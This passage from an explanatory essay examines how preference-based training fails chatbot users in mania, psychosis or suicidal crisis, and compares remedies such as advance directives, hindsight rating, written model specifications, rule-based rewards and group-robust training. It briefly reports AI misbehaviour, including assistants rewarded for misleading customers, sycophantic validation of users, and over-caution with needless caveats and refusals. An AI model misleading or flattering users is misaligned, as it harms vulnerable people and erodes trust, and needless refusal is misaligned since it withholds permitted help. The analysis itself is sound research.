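Like ordinary raters, clinicians see a crisis from outside, and they have professional duties that patients don't. Saltz and Leibowicz prepared their comparison for a March 2026 workshop that brought AI companies together with clinicians and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Some people with this experience avoid helplines because they fear being held in hospital against their will. Others worry that a call could bring the police, especially if they belong to a group at higher risk of police violence.

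A clinician may therefore see a helpline number as help while the user sees it as a threat. VERA-MH partly allows for this by crediting chatbots that address the user's reasons for avoiding help. Its developers also consulted people with lived experience when they wrote the marking scheme.

Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *From Lived Experience to Insight*, surveyed 283 people who had experienced mental health problems about harm from chatbots, and used their accounts to classify the psychological risks. Developers can use these accounts to learn what to look for, but they are not preference data, because the participants described past conversations instead of choosing between replies.

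No published study appears to have trained a reward model on the choices of people who have recovered from mania, psychosis or a suicidal crisis, so it is unknown whether they would choose differently from clinicians or ordinary raters. A recovered person may also misremember what they could have taken in at the time, because of the hot-cold empathy gap. They might still notice things that others miss, for example that a manic person reads "take a few days" as an insult, or that one question about sleep is easier to accept than a warning.

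### Deciding in advance

Psychiatry uses advance directives to deal with the difference between what a person wants when well and when ill. In a psychiatric advance directive, someone states while well what should happen if they become too ill to decide. They may name medicines that have helped or harmed them, a preferred hospital, or a person to make decisions for them. Some directives ask clinicians to overrule the person's objections during an episode. These are called self-binding directives, or Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely.

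People rarely write directives for their own future illness without help. In 2006 Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues reported a trial of 469 people with severe mental illness. Of those offered a session with a trained helper, 61% completed a directive or appointed a decision-maker, compared with 3% of those who received only written information. Psychiatrists judged the directives consistent with ordinary good practice, and nobody used one to refuse all treatment.

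The effect on later care is less certain. Trials of a related document, the joint crisis plan, which a patient agrees with their clinicians, have had mixed results. A small British trial by Claire Henderson and colleagues in 2004 found fewer compulsory admissions among people with a plan. A larger trial by Graham Thornicroft and colleagues in 2013, with 569 people, found almost no difference, with compulsory admissions for 18% of people with a plan and 20% of those without one.

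A French trial in 2022 was more encouraging. Aurélie Tinland and colleagues had peer workers, people with their own experience of mental illness, help patients with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder write directives. Over the following year, 27% of these patients were admitted compulsorily, compared with 40% of those receiving usual care.

In 2021 Tania Gergel and colleagues analysed written answers from 565 people in Britain who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and found that 82% favoured self-binding directives, mostly because they knew that illness distorted their thinking. Those in favour would presumably not want a chatbot to learn from the thumbs-up they gave while manic. But 18% did not endorse the idea, so a developer could not assume that every user with the diagnosis wanted to be restrained.

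A user could, while well, give a chatbot a similar instruction that if they mention sleeping very little and want to leave their job, it should save the resignation letter as a draft and suggest calling their sister. No rater could guess this preference, and it might justify a caution that would irritate other users. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a more limited feature, a "trusted contact" whom adult users would be able to name in advance.

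For an advance instruction to work, the chatbot would have to recognise the episode, whereas a clinician in hospital can examine the patient before acting on a directive. A manic user could also delete the instruction or open a different chatbot. And a directive depends on having been ill before, or at least expecting to be, which would exclude most of the patients in the study Dolan reported on, who were in a first episode. Developers might help those users more by collecting instructions from many people with bipolar disorder and giving these to raters as a guide, although nobody seems to have tried this.

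### Judging with hindsight

Raters could instead judge a reply after its consequences are known. In *RLHS* (short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) developed a training method based on this idea. They argue that a person who rates a reply immediately is rating a prediction of how things will turn out, so the chatbot can improve its rating by making that prediction too optimistic.

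Liang and colleagues' clearest example is a shopping assistant. A customer wants a television with a certain feature, and the assistant implies that a model has it. The customer is pleased and gives a high rating, then finds out at home that the feature is missing. Training on immediate ratings rewards the false impression. In RLHS, a language model simulates what happens after the advice, and the evaluator sees the simulated outcome before rating. Liang and colleagues found that assistants trained this way misled customers less. In a test with real people, these assistants helped users reach their goals more often and received higher satisfaction ratings.

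In the resignation letter example, a hindsight rater might learn that the user resigned, spent their savings in two weeks and then became depressed. That rater would probably prefer the cautious reply. Asking the user to rate the replies again a few months after the episode could also correct ratings that mania had distorted.

Hindsight helps less when a message does not reveal which users are manic. In the earlier example, 2% of the people who sent the same excited message were manic. An accurate simulation would show raters a disaster for some of that 2% and a good or harmless outcome for nearly everyone else. The reward model would still score validation higher, as it did when raters knew each writer's state, because each comparison counts equally, even when one reply leads to a ruined life. To change the result, raters would have to say how much better one reply was, or see many possible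 outcomes together before choosing.

A real user's hindsight is also reliable only if the distortion has ended, as the thumbs ratings of Claude conversations suggested. Mania usually passes, and the person may then regret the letter, but someone with a lasting delusion may later be grateful for the conversation that confirmed it.

### Whose judgement should count

Whether unsuitable raters are a fault depends on what raters are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible roles.

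In the first, which Coyne calls extension, raters apply the developer's standards to cases the developer has no time to judge. OpenAI's InstructGPT raters had this role, since the company selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers. Raters in this role are not supposed to represent the public, so it is not a fault if they don't. The developer may overrule any rater who departs from its standards.

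In the second role, raters provide evidence. If the evidence is about facts, such as whether a reply is likely to worsen a delusion, developers should choose raters with relevant knowledge. Coyne adds that people in a particular situation may foresee harms that outsiders miss, which is a reason to include many kinds of people without matching each group's share of the population. If the evidence is about what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a joke offensive, the raters should usually represent that community.

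In the third role, raters have authority, like a small legislature. Their decisions bind the developer because of whom they represent, so the group must be random and representative. Removing members for disagreeing with the researchers would defeat the purpose.

VERA-MH uses clinicians mainly in the extension role. Bentley and colleagues trained them to apply a standard and measured how consistently they applied it, which is the right check for that role. Agreement is also a sensible check when raters provide evidence about facts, but much less so when they represent a divided public.

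The psychiatrists' disagreements probably involve both facts and values. Whether a reply makes a suicidal person more likely to seek help is a factual question, even if nobody can answer it yet, so low agreement is a reason to distrust the ratings. Whether a chatbot must keep reminding people that it is an AI is partly a question of value, and more evidence may not settle it. Coyne recommends separating factual questions from questions of value and choosing different raters and methods for each. Jafari and colleagues want developers to measure agreement separately for each quality, ask experts to declare their outlook before rating, and send the most disputed cases for closer human review instead of averaging their ratings.

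Coyne also warns that a developer can appear to hand responsibility to experts or the public while keeping control of the standard. A company that advertises its work with clinicians could give this impression if its headline scores measure compliance with its own policies. OpenAI states that its scores refer to its own taxonomies, but a reader could easily miss this.

Raters in the extension role need not resemble the users, but they do need to judge correctly what the developer wants. OpenAI says it wants ChatGPT to respond safely to possible signs of mania, so a rater who cannot recognise those signs is a poor choice even by OpenAI's own standard. Coyne accepts that a developer that aims to follow an outside standard of harm should choose raters who can recognise that harm. For tail users, this is a reason to recruit clinicians and people who have recovered from an episode in far greater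 numbers than their share of the population.

The knowledge that clinicians and people with lived experience have does not entitle them to decide everything. A psychiatrist can estimate how badly a congratulatory reply might harm a manic user, and someone who has been manic can describe what it would have led them to do. But the other 98% of excited users should also have a say in how much unwanted concern they put up with to prevent that harm, because that is not a clinical question. A representative panel could speak for them, but it would include almost nobody from the manic 2%, so it would need to hear from people who have been manic before it voted.

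## Written principles in place of rater preferences

A developer can write down the standard a clinician would use to rate replies one at a time, and have a language model apply it to millions of replies. The developer then doesn't need raters who understand mania, or a sample that happens to include manic users. But somebody still has to choose the standard, and the model has to apply it as intended.

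### From a written rule to a reward

For the user who has slept three hours a night all week and wants a resignation letter, the developer could write a principle that the chatbot should not encourage a risky decision when the user shows signs of mania. The developer then gathers messages to which the principle applies, and can have a model write them if real ones are scarce. After the chatbot answers each message, the developer can have a model criticise the reply against the principle and rewrite it, then train the chatbot to imitate the rewritten version. The developer can also have a model judge which of several replies best fits the principle, and use those judgments as the reward in place of raters' choices.

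Yuntao Bai, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic combined both methods in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each critique or comparison. Anthropic replaced raters' choices only for harmlessness and still used them to teach helpfulness. A request for a resignation letter looks like a matter of helpfulness, so the raters' taste would probably have decided what kind of letter the model wrote.

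At OpenAI, Tong Mu, Alec Helyar and colleagues broke safety rules into small statements that a model can check, such as whether a reply apologises or judges the user (*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, 2024). A judge model estimates how likely each statement is to be true of a reply. The developer adds a weighted sum of these estimates to the ordinary reward model's score. The team developed the method partly because some raters had favoured replies to self-harm requests that gave an American hotline number, which was no use to suicidal users in other countries. Correcting this error through preferences would have meant collecting new ratings.

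Whether a rule like this overturns the raters' preference depends on its weight. In the earlier example of a label error, raters gave the congratulation a lead of 0.85 points even though the user was plainly manic. Suppose the judge is 95% sure that the cautious reply mentions the missing sleep and 5% sure that the congratulation does. With a weight of 2, the rule adds 1.8 points to the cautious reply's lead over the congratulation, putting it 0.95 points ahead. With a weight of 0.5, the rule adds only 0.45 points, so the congratulation still scores higher.

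*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024), also from OpenAI, describes a way to train models that reason in writing before they answer. A model receives a prompt together with the relevant safety policy, reasons about how the policy applies, and answers. A judge model that also has the policy selects the best examples. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the policy. Finally, OpenAI trains the model with reinforcement learning, using the judge's scores as the reward. Such a model can work out whether a sleepless user's plan falls under a rule, even if raters have never compared replies to a similar plan.

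Developers still use methods derived from these in 2026. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists deliberative alignment as one of the techniques that help models follow the company's written rules, but calls it an incomplete solution. Anthropic has Claude use its constitution to produce training conversations, write replies and rank them. The rubrics that developers now write for individual prompts are closely related to rule-based rewards.

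### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written

OpenAI's Model Spec gives each rule a level of authority. Users can override many of the defaults, but nobody can override a "root" rule in a conversation. In the October 2025 version, the root rule against encouraging self-harm also covers delusions and mania. The model should acknowledge what a person feels without affirming an ungrounded belief that could lead to distress.

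The same version covers indirect signs of suicide risk. In one example, a user has lost their job, can't pay the rent and asks where to buy a rope. The approved reply expresses concern and suggests a crisis line, while the rejected one expresses sympathy and names some shops. A separate root rule forbids the model from building a relationship that undermines the user's ability or desire to have relationships with people. When a user is considering dropping all their friends, the approved reply says a break can help but warns that cutting everyone off may leave them lonelier.

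The published version of this text did not cause the improvement that clinicians saw in GPT-5, because OpenAI released the model more than three weeks before it published the new rules on 27 October 2025. OpenAI said the new wording made longstanding goals more explicit. The more detailed taxonomies that OpenAI used to teach the model are a likelier cause.

OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it added principles for users under 18 in December 2025 and clarified in August 2026 how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The current version dates from 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes its reorganisation around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the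 people affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A new subsection explains how models should use earlier conversations and memories to understand what someone wants. That could help a model account for something the current conversation doesn't reveal, such as a lack of sleep, if the user mentioned it in an earlier one.

Anthropic took a different approach in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026). The company generally prefers to explain its reasons and cultivate judgement, and keeps firm rules for cases where mistakes would be very serious or judgement is unreliable. It wants Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic, and accepts users relying on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. If someone depends on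 Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

The constitution explains Anthropic's distrust of rigid instructions with the example of a rule that Claude always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this does not serve the person. Askell and colleagues fear that training Claude on this rule would teach it more broadly that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. This is their current understanding of how training generalises, and they offer no test of this particular rule.

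### A sleepless user with a discovery

A user who has slept three hours in four nights might announce a discovery that will change the world and ask for help quitting their job. The signs of mania are stronger here than in the resignation letter. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* lists sleep disruption, social isolation and stimulant use among the circumstances of documented AI-associated delusions.

The October 2025 Spec contains a very similar case. A user who hasn't slept for two nights feels incredible and close to universal truths, and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow to see the Northern Lights. The approved reply acknowledges the user's energy, points out the lack of sleep and possible impulsiveness, and suggests rest and a talk with a professional or a loved one, without listing any flights. The rejected reply celebrates the energy and lists flights.

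Applied to the user with the discovery, the two companies' texts would probably lead to these replies:

| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Missing sleep | Mention it and suggest rest and talking to someone | Raise it out of concern for the user's wellbeing |
| The discovery | Acknowledge the excitement without endorsing the claim | Be honest about doubts |
| The resignation | Leave the letter out of the first reply, as with the flights | Weigh the request against the risk; may offer a draft |
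| If the user insists | Keep to the root rule on mania, but leave the decision to the user | Lean towards the user's right to decide |

The replies would be similar at first but could diverge if the user insists. Anthropic says that when someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally err on the side of their autonomy. Quitting a job is legal, but it may also affect a family that depends on the user's salary.

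OpenAI seems to take a similar approach in its current text. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that asks the model to consider how users might respond if they saw consequences they had overlooked or had time to think. One example is an angry email that the user might regret sending. But the model should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision the user has made. This is good advice when the user is angry and can calm down and reconsider, but a manic user may be unable to do that for weeks.

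Refusing to write the letter at all is hard to defend on practical grounds, because anyone can write a two-sentence resignation letter or open another chatbot. Offering to draft it while suggesting the person wait a few days before sending it at least keeps them talking. Helping with the flights is different, because a link to a cheap fare makes it easier to act on an expensive impulse.

### What a written rule can do that votes cannot

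In the earlier example, a user wrote an excited message that mentioned hardly sleeping, and informed raters barely favoured caution. Someone writing a rule can consider the stakes, which the raters' votes did not reflect.

Suppose 10,000 people send the excited message, of whom 200 are manic. At the earlier rates, 120 manic users and 196 well users mention hardly sleeping. A rule could require a cautious reply to all 316. If encouragement gives a well user 1 point of benefit and does a manic user 100 points of harm, the rule prevents up to 12,000 points of harm and gives up 196 points of benefit. The rule would still be worth having if the harm to each manic user were only 2 points. Replying cautiously to all 10,000 would prevent up to 20,000 points of harm but give up 9,800 points of benefit. These totals assume that a cautious reply always prevents the harm, but sometimes it won't.

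Anthropic suggests a similar exercise in the constitution. Because Claude usually cannot verify who it is talking to, it can imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the reply that would be best as a general policy. For some requests, the potential harm to others could be severe enough to justify refusing even if only one sender in a million would cause it. This is a better way to think about hidden states than counting votes, although somebody still has to estimate the harm.

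A written criterion may also override a model's own preferences, since the models in *DistressBench* could usually identify the reply that met a criterion even when they had not rated it as the better message. A judge given the right criterion may therefore produce better rewards than the same judge asked only which reply is better. However, the criteria in that study were written for individual conversations, and a general principle gives a judge much less guidance.

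Outsiders can also inspect a written target. OpenAI argues that a public text helps people tell whether a behaviour is a mistake or a deliberate choice. A psychiatrist who thinks the Iceland reply is too cold can quote it and propose a better one, but could not do this with a preference hidden inside a reward model. A commentary presented in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* criticises parts of Anthropic's document but welcomes its publication for a similar reason.

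The published texts are incomplete. OpenAI acknowledges that its Model Spec leaves out some internal policy distinctions, and Anthropic gives Claude supplementary guidance on sensitive subjects such as medical advice, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. The details that matter most to a manic user may be in unpublished documents.

### A few authors and their vague words

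One objection to a written target is that it replaces many raters with a few authors, but the difference in numbers is smaller than it sounds. OpenAI says dozens of people have contributed text to the Spec and many more have commented, while InstructGPT had about 40 raters. Claude's constitution has two lead authors and many contributors, including several Claude models, and Anthropic consulted outside experts in fields such as law and psychology. These authors differ from tail users at least as much as raters do, and they are more likely to share an employer's outlook. If they misjudge what a frightened person needs, the mistake affects every conversation the rule governs.

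The wording also tends to be vaguest where clinicians disagree. "Safely and empathetically" could describe the reply that any of the three Stanford psychiatrists preferred. OpenAI uses examples in the Spec to narrow the meaning. One pair concerns a user who believes newscasters can read their thoughts. If the user shows no distress, OpenAI approves a reply that calls this interesting and gently asks about times when the newscasters did not match the user's thoughts. If the user says it is becoming stressful, OpenAI labels the same reply as having "minor issues" and approves one that suggests a clinician and a crisis line. A clinician might reasonably object that an untroubled person with this belief needs help too, since people in mania often feel wonderful.

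Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the October 2026 Spec have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The older Iceland example, which OpenAI titled "Prominent signs of mania", has the same weakness because the user shows almost every warning sign at once. It gives little guidance on a user who sleeps three hours a night, sounds cheerful and wants a letter.

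For such users, another part of the Spec may apply instead. OpenAI wants its models to assume good intentions. In its example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without asking for an ethical justification. A model would usually help a manic person with a business plan in the same way, unless it detected the mania.

The 2025 Spec also tells the model to default to inaction when two root rules conflict. That makes sense for an AI agent about to delete a file, but it would be a poor rule for a conversation with someone who has just said they want to die, where silence is harmful. Elsewhere, OpenAI tells the model never to change the subject or leave such a conversation.

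The Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* argues that Anthropic creates risks for users by writing as though Claude had a sense of self and wellbeing. This could matter for users whose delusions concern the AI itself, though the argument comes without evidence that the constitution has harmed anyone.

### Judges trained on the old preferences

An AI judge's interpretation of written principles depends on habits it learned in training, some of them from raters. The judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose sycophantic replies far more often than people did, and those in the VERA-MH study missed some replies that clinicians considered dangerous. A principle against encouraging mania gives little protection if the judge interprets congratulating a manic user as warmth.

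In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang, Henry Sleight and colleagues studied vague rules by generating more than 300,000 prompts that forced a choice between two values and comparing the answers of 12 models. Where the answers diverged most, frequent violations of the Spec by OpenAI's models were 5 to 13 times as common as usual. Three AI judges agreed only moderately on which replies complied. The prompts covered many subjects besides mental health, but a request to help a possibly manic person resign forces the same kind of choice, between autonomy and wellbeing.

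A model can break even a clear rule when another part of the reward favors doing so. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy when the company released the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025. The study tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' own documents, using the developers' models as judges, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%.

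OpenAI gives several reasons why its models depart from the Spec. Training may lag behind a new version of the Spec or accidentally teach the opposite of what it says. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then fail on unfamiliar cases. OpenAI adds that no training process can cover all the rare situations that appear only at scale. Written principles therefore reduce coverage error without removing it. An author can address mania in a sentence, but the developer still has to train the model on enough varied examples of what manic people write.

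### Principles written for mental health

Few researchers have tested a constitution written for mental health. In *Domain-Specific Constitutional AI* (2025), Chenhan Lyu and colleagues applied Constitutional AI with mental health principles, arguing that general safeguards can miss signs of distress. The seven counselling principles behind PsyCoPref are another example, although the researchers did not call them a constitution. Averaging the scores for those principles could let a dangerous reply go unnoticed, so a constitution for crises would need a rule for when one principle outweighs the rest.

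In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Sandipan Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic trained models with little more than the instruction to do what is best for humanity. Large models became broadly harmless, but longer constitutions still gave better control over particular harms. Mania and suicide risk are particular harms with their own warning signs, so this result favours detailed principles for replies to users at risk of them.

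In *C3AI* (2025), Yara Kyrychenko and colleagues compared ways of wording principles. Principles that described good behaviour matched people's preferences better than prohibitions did, but the trained models followed the prohibitions more reliably. The models in *DistressBench* likewise avoided harmful content well but often failed to de-escalate. It may be easier to train a model to follow "do not encourage mania" than "help this person slow down", though the second principle is closer to what the user needs.

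### Asking the public

Developers have asked members of the public to help write principles, partly to answer the complaint that too few people write them. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Roughly half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own, and it put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities. A model trained on it was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's text and showed less social bias.

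The organisers kept statements that won support across different groups of voters. This excluded the most divisive statements, including one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. How much unwanted concern an AI should show excited users is a similarly divisive question. A method that keeps only statements with broad support will tend to leave such questions to the company.

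OpenAI ran pilot studies in early 2025 in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. It acknowledged that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. It made further changes to the Spec that September after a larger exercise called Collective Alignment. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of the principles for under-18s that OpenAI added in December.

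Like a balanced panel of raters, a group of 1,000 members of the public would include hardly anyone in mania or psychosis. Public input on written principles can still help these users more than such a panel, because one person's argument can change a text that everyone else then reads, while the same person would add only a handful of votes to a preference dataset. But this can happen only if the organisers invite people who have been manic or suicidal, and if those people persuade a majority.

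### The cost of over-caution

The rule about sleep in the earlier calculation would give unwanted caution to 196 well users for every 120 manic users it reached. Some of the 196 would be new parents or night workers. Others would have bipolar disorder but be well, and they might tire of a chatbot questioning their sleep whenever they had good news.

Caution can also fail people in trouble. Someone who admits to suicidal thoughts for the first time may need to be heard before they can consider a helpline. OpenAI recognises this in the Spec, where it considers a user who says they might kill themselves. It rejects a reply that begins by explaining that the chatbot is not a therapist, another that insists on all the good things in life, and a third that changes the subject. Askell and colleagues write that unhelpfulness is never "trivially safe", and list needless caveats and unrequested lectures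 among the failures they want Claude to avoid.

Training on principles can also produce formulaic kindness. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues found that if they trained the chatbot for too long, it became harsh or added stock phrases to most of its replies, such as one telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". That phrase scored well with the judge, but a despairing person who received it twice would probably notice that it had little to do with what they had written.

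Written rules can reduce over-caution as well as cause it. In a study of rule-based rewards, OpenAI researchers gave models a single score for avoiding both unsafe replies and needless refusals. The model trained with rules scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human safety ratings. People writing rules can specify that a reply should not lecture, whereas raters told to watch for danger may simply reward refusal.

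Commercial pressure complicates the choice. In March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to cut unnecessary caveats and dead ends, and said the change reflected user feedback. Anthropic had also reduced pushback in Opus 4.5. Most people who complain about caveats are well, so their feedback does not show what the caveats did for users who are unwell. A death in the news pushes companies toward more caveats and pushback, but it is little evidence about the millions of users who were merely annoyed.

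How much a rule harms well users depends heavily on the reply it requires. If the chatbot withholds the resignation letter and recommends a psychiatrist, a well user loses the help they asked for and may feel insulted. If it instead drafts the letter, asks one question about sleep and suggests waiting until Monday to send it, the user loses a few seconds. If that loss is a tenth of the original, the 196 well users would lose about 20 points in total. But the lighter reply may protect manic users less, and no published experiment has compared the two.

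## Giving rare users more weight in training

A reward model learns little from cases that are rare in its training data, whereas a written rule applies in full however rare the case. Developers can add more of those cases to the data, or change what training optimises so that results for a small group count for more. Researchers have tested most methods of changing what training optimises on differences of taste or opinion. Mania and crisis are harder to fit into these methods.

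### Repeating the hard cases

The simplest method is oversampling, which means training on rare cases more often than they occur. The developer either collects extra examples of these cases or gives each one more weight in the loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

In the earlier example, 2% of the people who sent an excited message were manic, and raters who knew each writer's state favored the validating reply by 0.79 points. If the developer counts every comparison from a manic writer 22 times, those comparisons carry 31% of the weight and the two replies tie. If it counts them 49 times, the cautious reply leads by 0.51 points. The extra weight accounts for the stakes, which the raters' votes don't measure. But the reward model still can't distinguish manic writers from the others, so everyone who sends the message gets the cautious reply.

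The method also depends on the labels. Raters who don't know which writers are manic choose validation 70% of the time for both groups, and repeating the manic writers' examples in training doesn't change that.

Giving rare users' conversations more weight also adds no new information. Ten conversations counted a hundred times each still come from ten people at most. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes that a minority's data may be too scarce to represent the group. In its tests, leading methods for protecting small groups failed when the only change was how the data were split between training and testing. *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) argues that rebalancing groups can also teach a model to react to superficial wording with safe but generic replies. For example,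 a chatbot might learn to answer any mention of three hours' sleep with a paragraph about professional support, and many new parents would then receive that reply.

### Training on simulated patients

Developers can also generate rare cases. At Google DeepMind, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues did this for the interview in which a clinician takes a new patient's history (*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, 2026).

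A language model wrote 48,243 patient scenarios in 15 areas of psychiatry, including psychosis and self-harm, emphasizing medium and hard cases. Another model played the patients. It was given the diagnosis but held back important facts until the interviewer earned some trust or asked the right question. The model that wrote the scenarios scored each interview, with large penalties for safety failures. About half the clinical score depended on diagnosis and management, so warmth alone could not earn a high reward. Reinforcement learning made interviews like the high-scoring ones more likely.

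The researchers tested the result on 256 new simulated cases designed to provoke failures.

| Failure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Did not send a life-threatening crisis to urgent care | 30.5% | 12.9% |
| Missed warning signs of acute harm | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Recommended an unsafe treatment | 6.2% | 0.8% |

The improvement carried over when 32 psychiatrists played the patients. Other psychiatrists scored the trained model higher in 46 of 60 matched pairs of interviews. But the standardised gain was 0.71, compared with 2.11 when models played the patients and did the scoring. A case's improvement in simulation was also almost unrelated to its improvement with psychiatrists. Simulation seems to work better for training a model than for measuring how much it has learned.

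Most of the remaining failures involved patients who hid a crisis behind ordinary physical complaints. Schmidgall and colleagues note that an output filter cannot catch such a failure, because the filter has nothing to block when the chatbot fails to ask a question.

A general chatbot would need different training. Everyone in these simulations had come for a psychiatric interview, so the reward did not measure the downside of asking a well person about their mental health. When psychiatrists acted as patients, the trained model took a median of 60 turns per interview, compared with 8 for the original. Few people who want help with a resignation letter would accept such a long interview. The researchers also warn that rewarding a model for getting guarded patients to talk could teach it manipulative shortcuts. Clinicians did not individually review the diagnoses and treatments in the training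 scenarios, so the model that wrote them may have introduced some label errors.

### Maximising the reward of the worst-off group

Ordinary training raises the average reward, which a small group barely affects. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train the chatbot for whichever group is doing worst:

maximise over π: min over groups u of R_u(π) − β × D(π, π₀)

Here π is the chatbot, and R_u(π) is the average score its replies get from group u's own reward model. D measures how far the chatbot has moved from its starting version π₀, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving.

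To find the groups, the method starts with several reward models and assigns each person to the one that best predicts their choices. It retrains each model on the choices of the people assigned to it and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. At every step of chatbot training, it finds the group with the lowest reward and updates the chatbot to raise that reward.

The large experiments used GPT-4 to simulate annotators with different preferences about the style of a reply. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model matched the minority's preferences only 42% of the time, compared with 70% when the groups were equal in size. Chatbots trained on the ten-to-one data beat the starting model about 45% of the time by the minority's standards. With MaxMin, that rose to between 56% and 60%, and results for the majority improved slightly too.

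That comparison overstates the method's benefit, because the MaxMin reward models were apparently trained on groups of equal size. The gain over ordinary training on equal groups was 2 to 8 percentage points on 50 test prompts.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same principle without a separate reward model. The method trains the chatbot directly on preference pairs, adds the group's identity to each prompt, and gives more weight to groups with higher accumulated loss. In synthetic tests, this protected the worst-off group better than weighting each comparison by the inverse of its group's size, because some groups are hard to learn for reasons other than size.

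They then trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The method improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gaps between countries. If the researchers numbered the countries in the order they listed them, the two worst-served were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had supplied the most data. That would mean the group with the highest loss is not always the rarest, so the extra weight could go to people other than tail users.

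*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) compares each reply's reward with the pattern of rewards in its own preference group, so that a large group does not outweigh a small one. *TPO* (2026) extends group-robust training to unfamiliar data, but still needs a group label for every comparison. No published study appears to have tried any of the methods in this section on users in mania, psychosis or suicidal crisis.

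These methods call for caution partly because they treat a group's own choices as the measure of its welfare. That is reasonable for people who like short answers, but manic users would probably choose the congratulatory reply, and training to raise their reward would give them more replies like it. For manic users, the developer would have to use the choices of clinicians or recovered patients instead. Coyne accepts that extra weight for a minority can make sense when raters supply evidence or hold authority, but sees little reason for it when they only apply the developer's standard.

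Another problem with the max-min rule is that it ignores the size of the worst-off group. In the earlier example, caution was better on average only if encouragement did a manic writer more than 49 points of harm. Under the max-min rule, caution is better if encouragement does a manic writer any harm at all, even if only one writer in a million is manic. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case objective may be too conservative. They offer a setting that blends it with the average, but leave open how to choose the blend.

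A method that gives more weight to conversations with higher loss can also go wrong when judges disagree. If judges split 60 to 40, even a perfect model has an average loss of 0.67 per comparison, compared with 0.33 if they split 90 to 10. The Stanford psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, so training could keep adding weight to those conversations after the model has learned all it can from them.

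### Reward models that take account of the user

A developer can give the reward model information about the user instead of looking for one reply that suits everybody. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) uses a person's earlier comparisons to infer a hidden variable that roughly summarizes their preferences. The reward then depends on the message, the reply and this variable, so different replies to the same message can score highly for different users. The method predicted rewards accurately in simulated settings, but it needs several labelled comparisons from each user, as *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) explains.

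Those comparisons reflect what the user preferred when making them. If a user with bipolar disorder made them while well, the reward model will predict those same preferences during an episode. If the user made them while manic, it will learn to give higher scores to congratulatory replies. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a newer version that behaves more like an ordinary reward model when it has little reliable evidence about a user. This works well enough for matters of taste, but it would treat someone in a first episode like everyone else.

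A fuller profile could also reduce needless caution. In the study by Kempermann and colleagues, an AI judge given the user's circumstances rated advice to the least vulnerable users at 5 to 6 out of 7, compared with about 5 without that information. But *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) warns that a user's ordinary history can make a harmful request look legitimate to a chatbot.

### A group that people enter and leave

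Any method that treats groups or users differently has to establish who belongs to which group. People can report their country in a survey, and their answer will probably be the same next month. But mania may last only weeks, and the person may not know that anything is wrong. MaxMin's procedure puts each person in a single group, so it can't account for someone who is manic for a few weeks and then recovers.

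Some methods look for groups without using group labels, by clustering similar examples or by treating the examples with the largest errors as a likely minority. But careless rating also causes large errors, and clustering may group a manic user's business plan with everyone else's.

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty during training, because simulated patients come with a diagnosis and real patients could volunteer theirs. Once the chatbot is in use, it has only the current conversation and any saved memory of earlier ones.

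### Finding one user in 1,400

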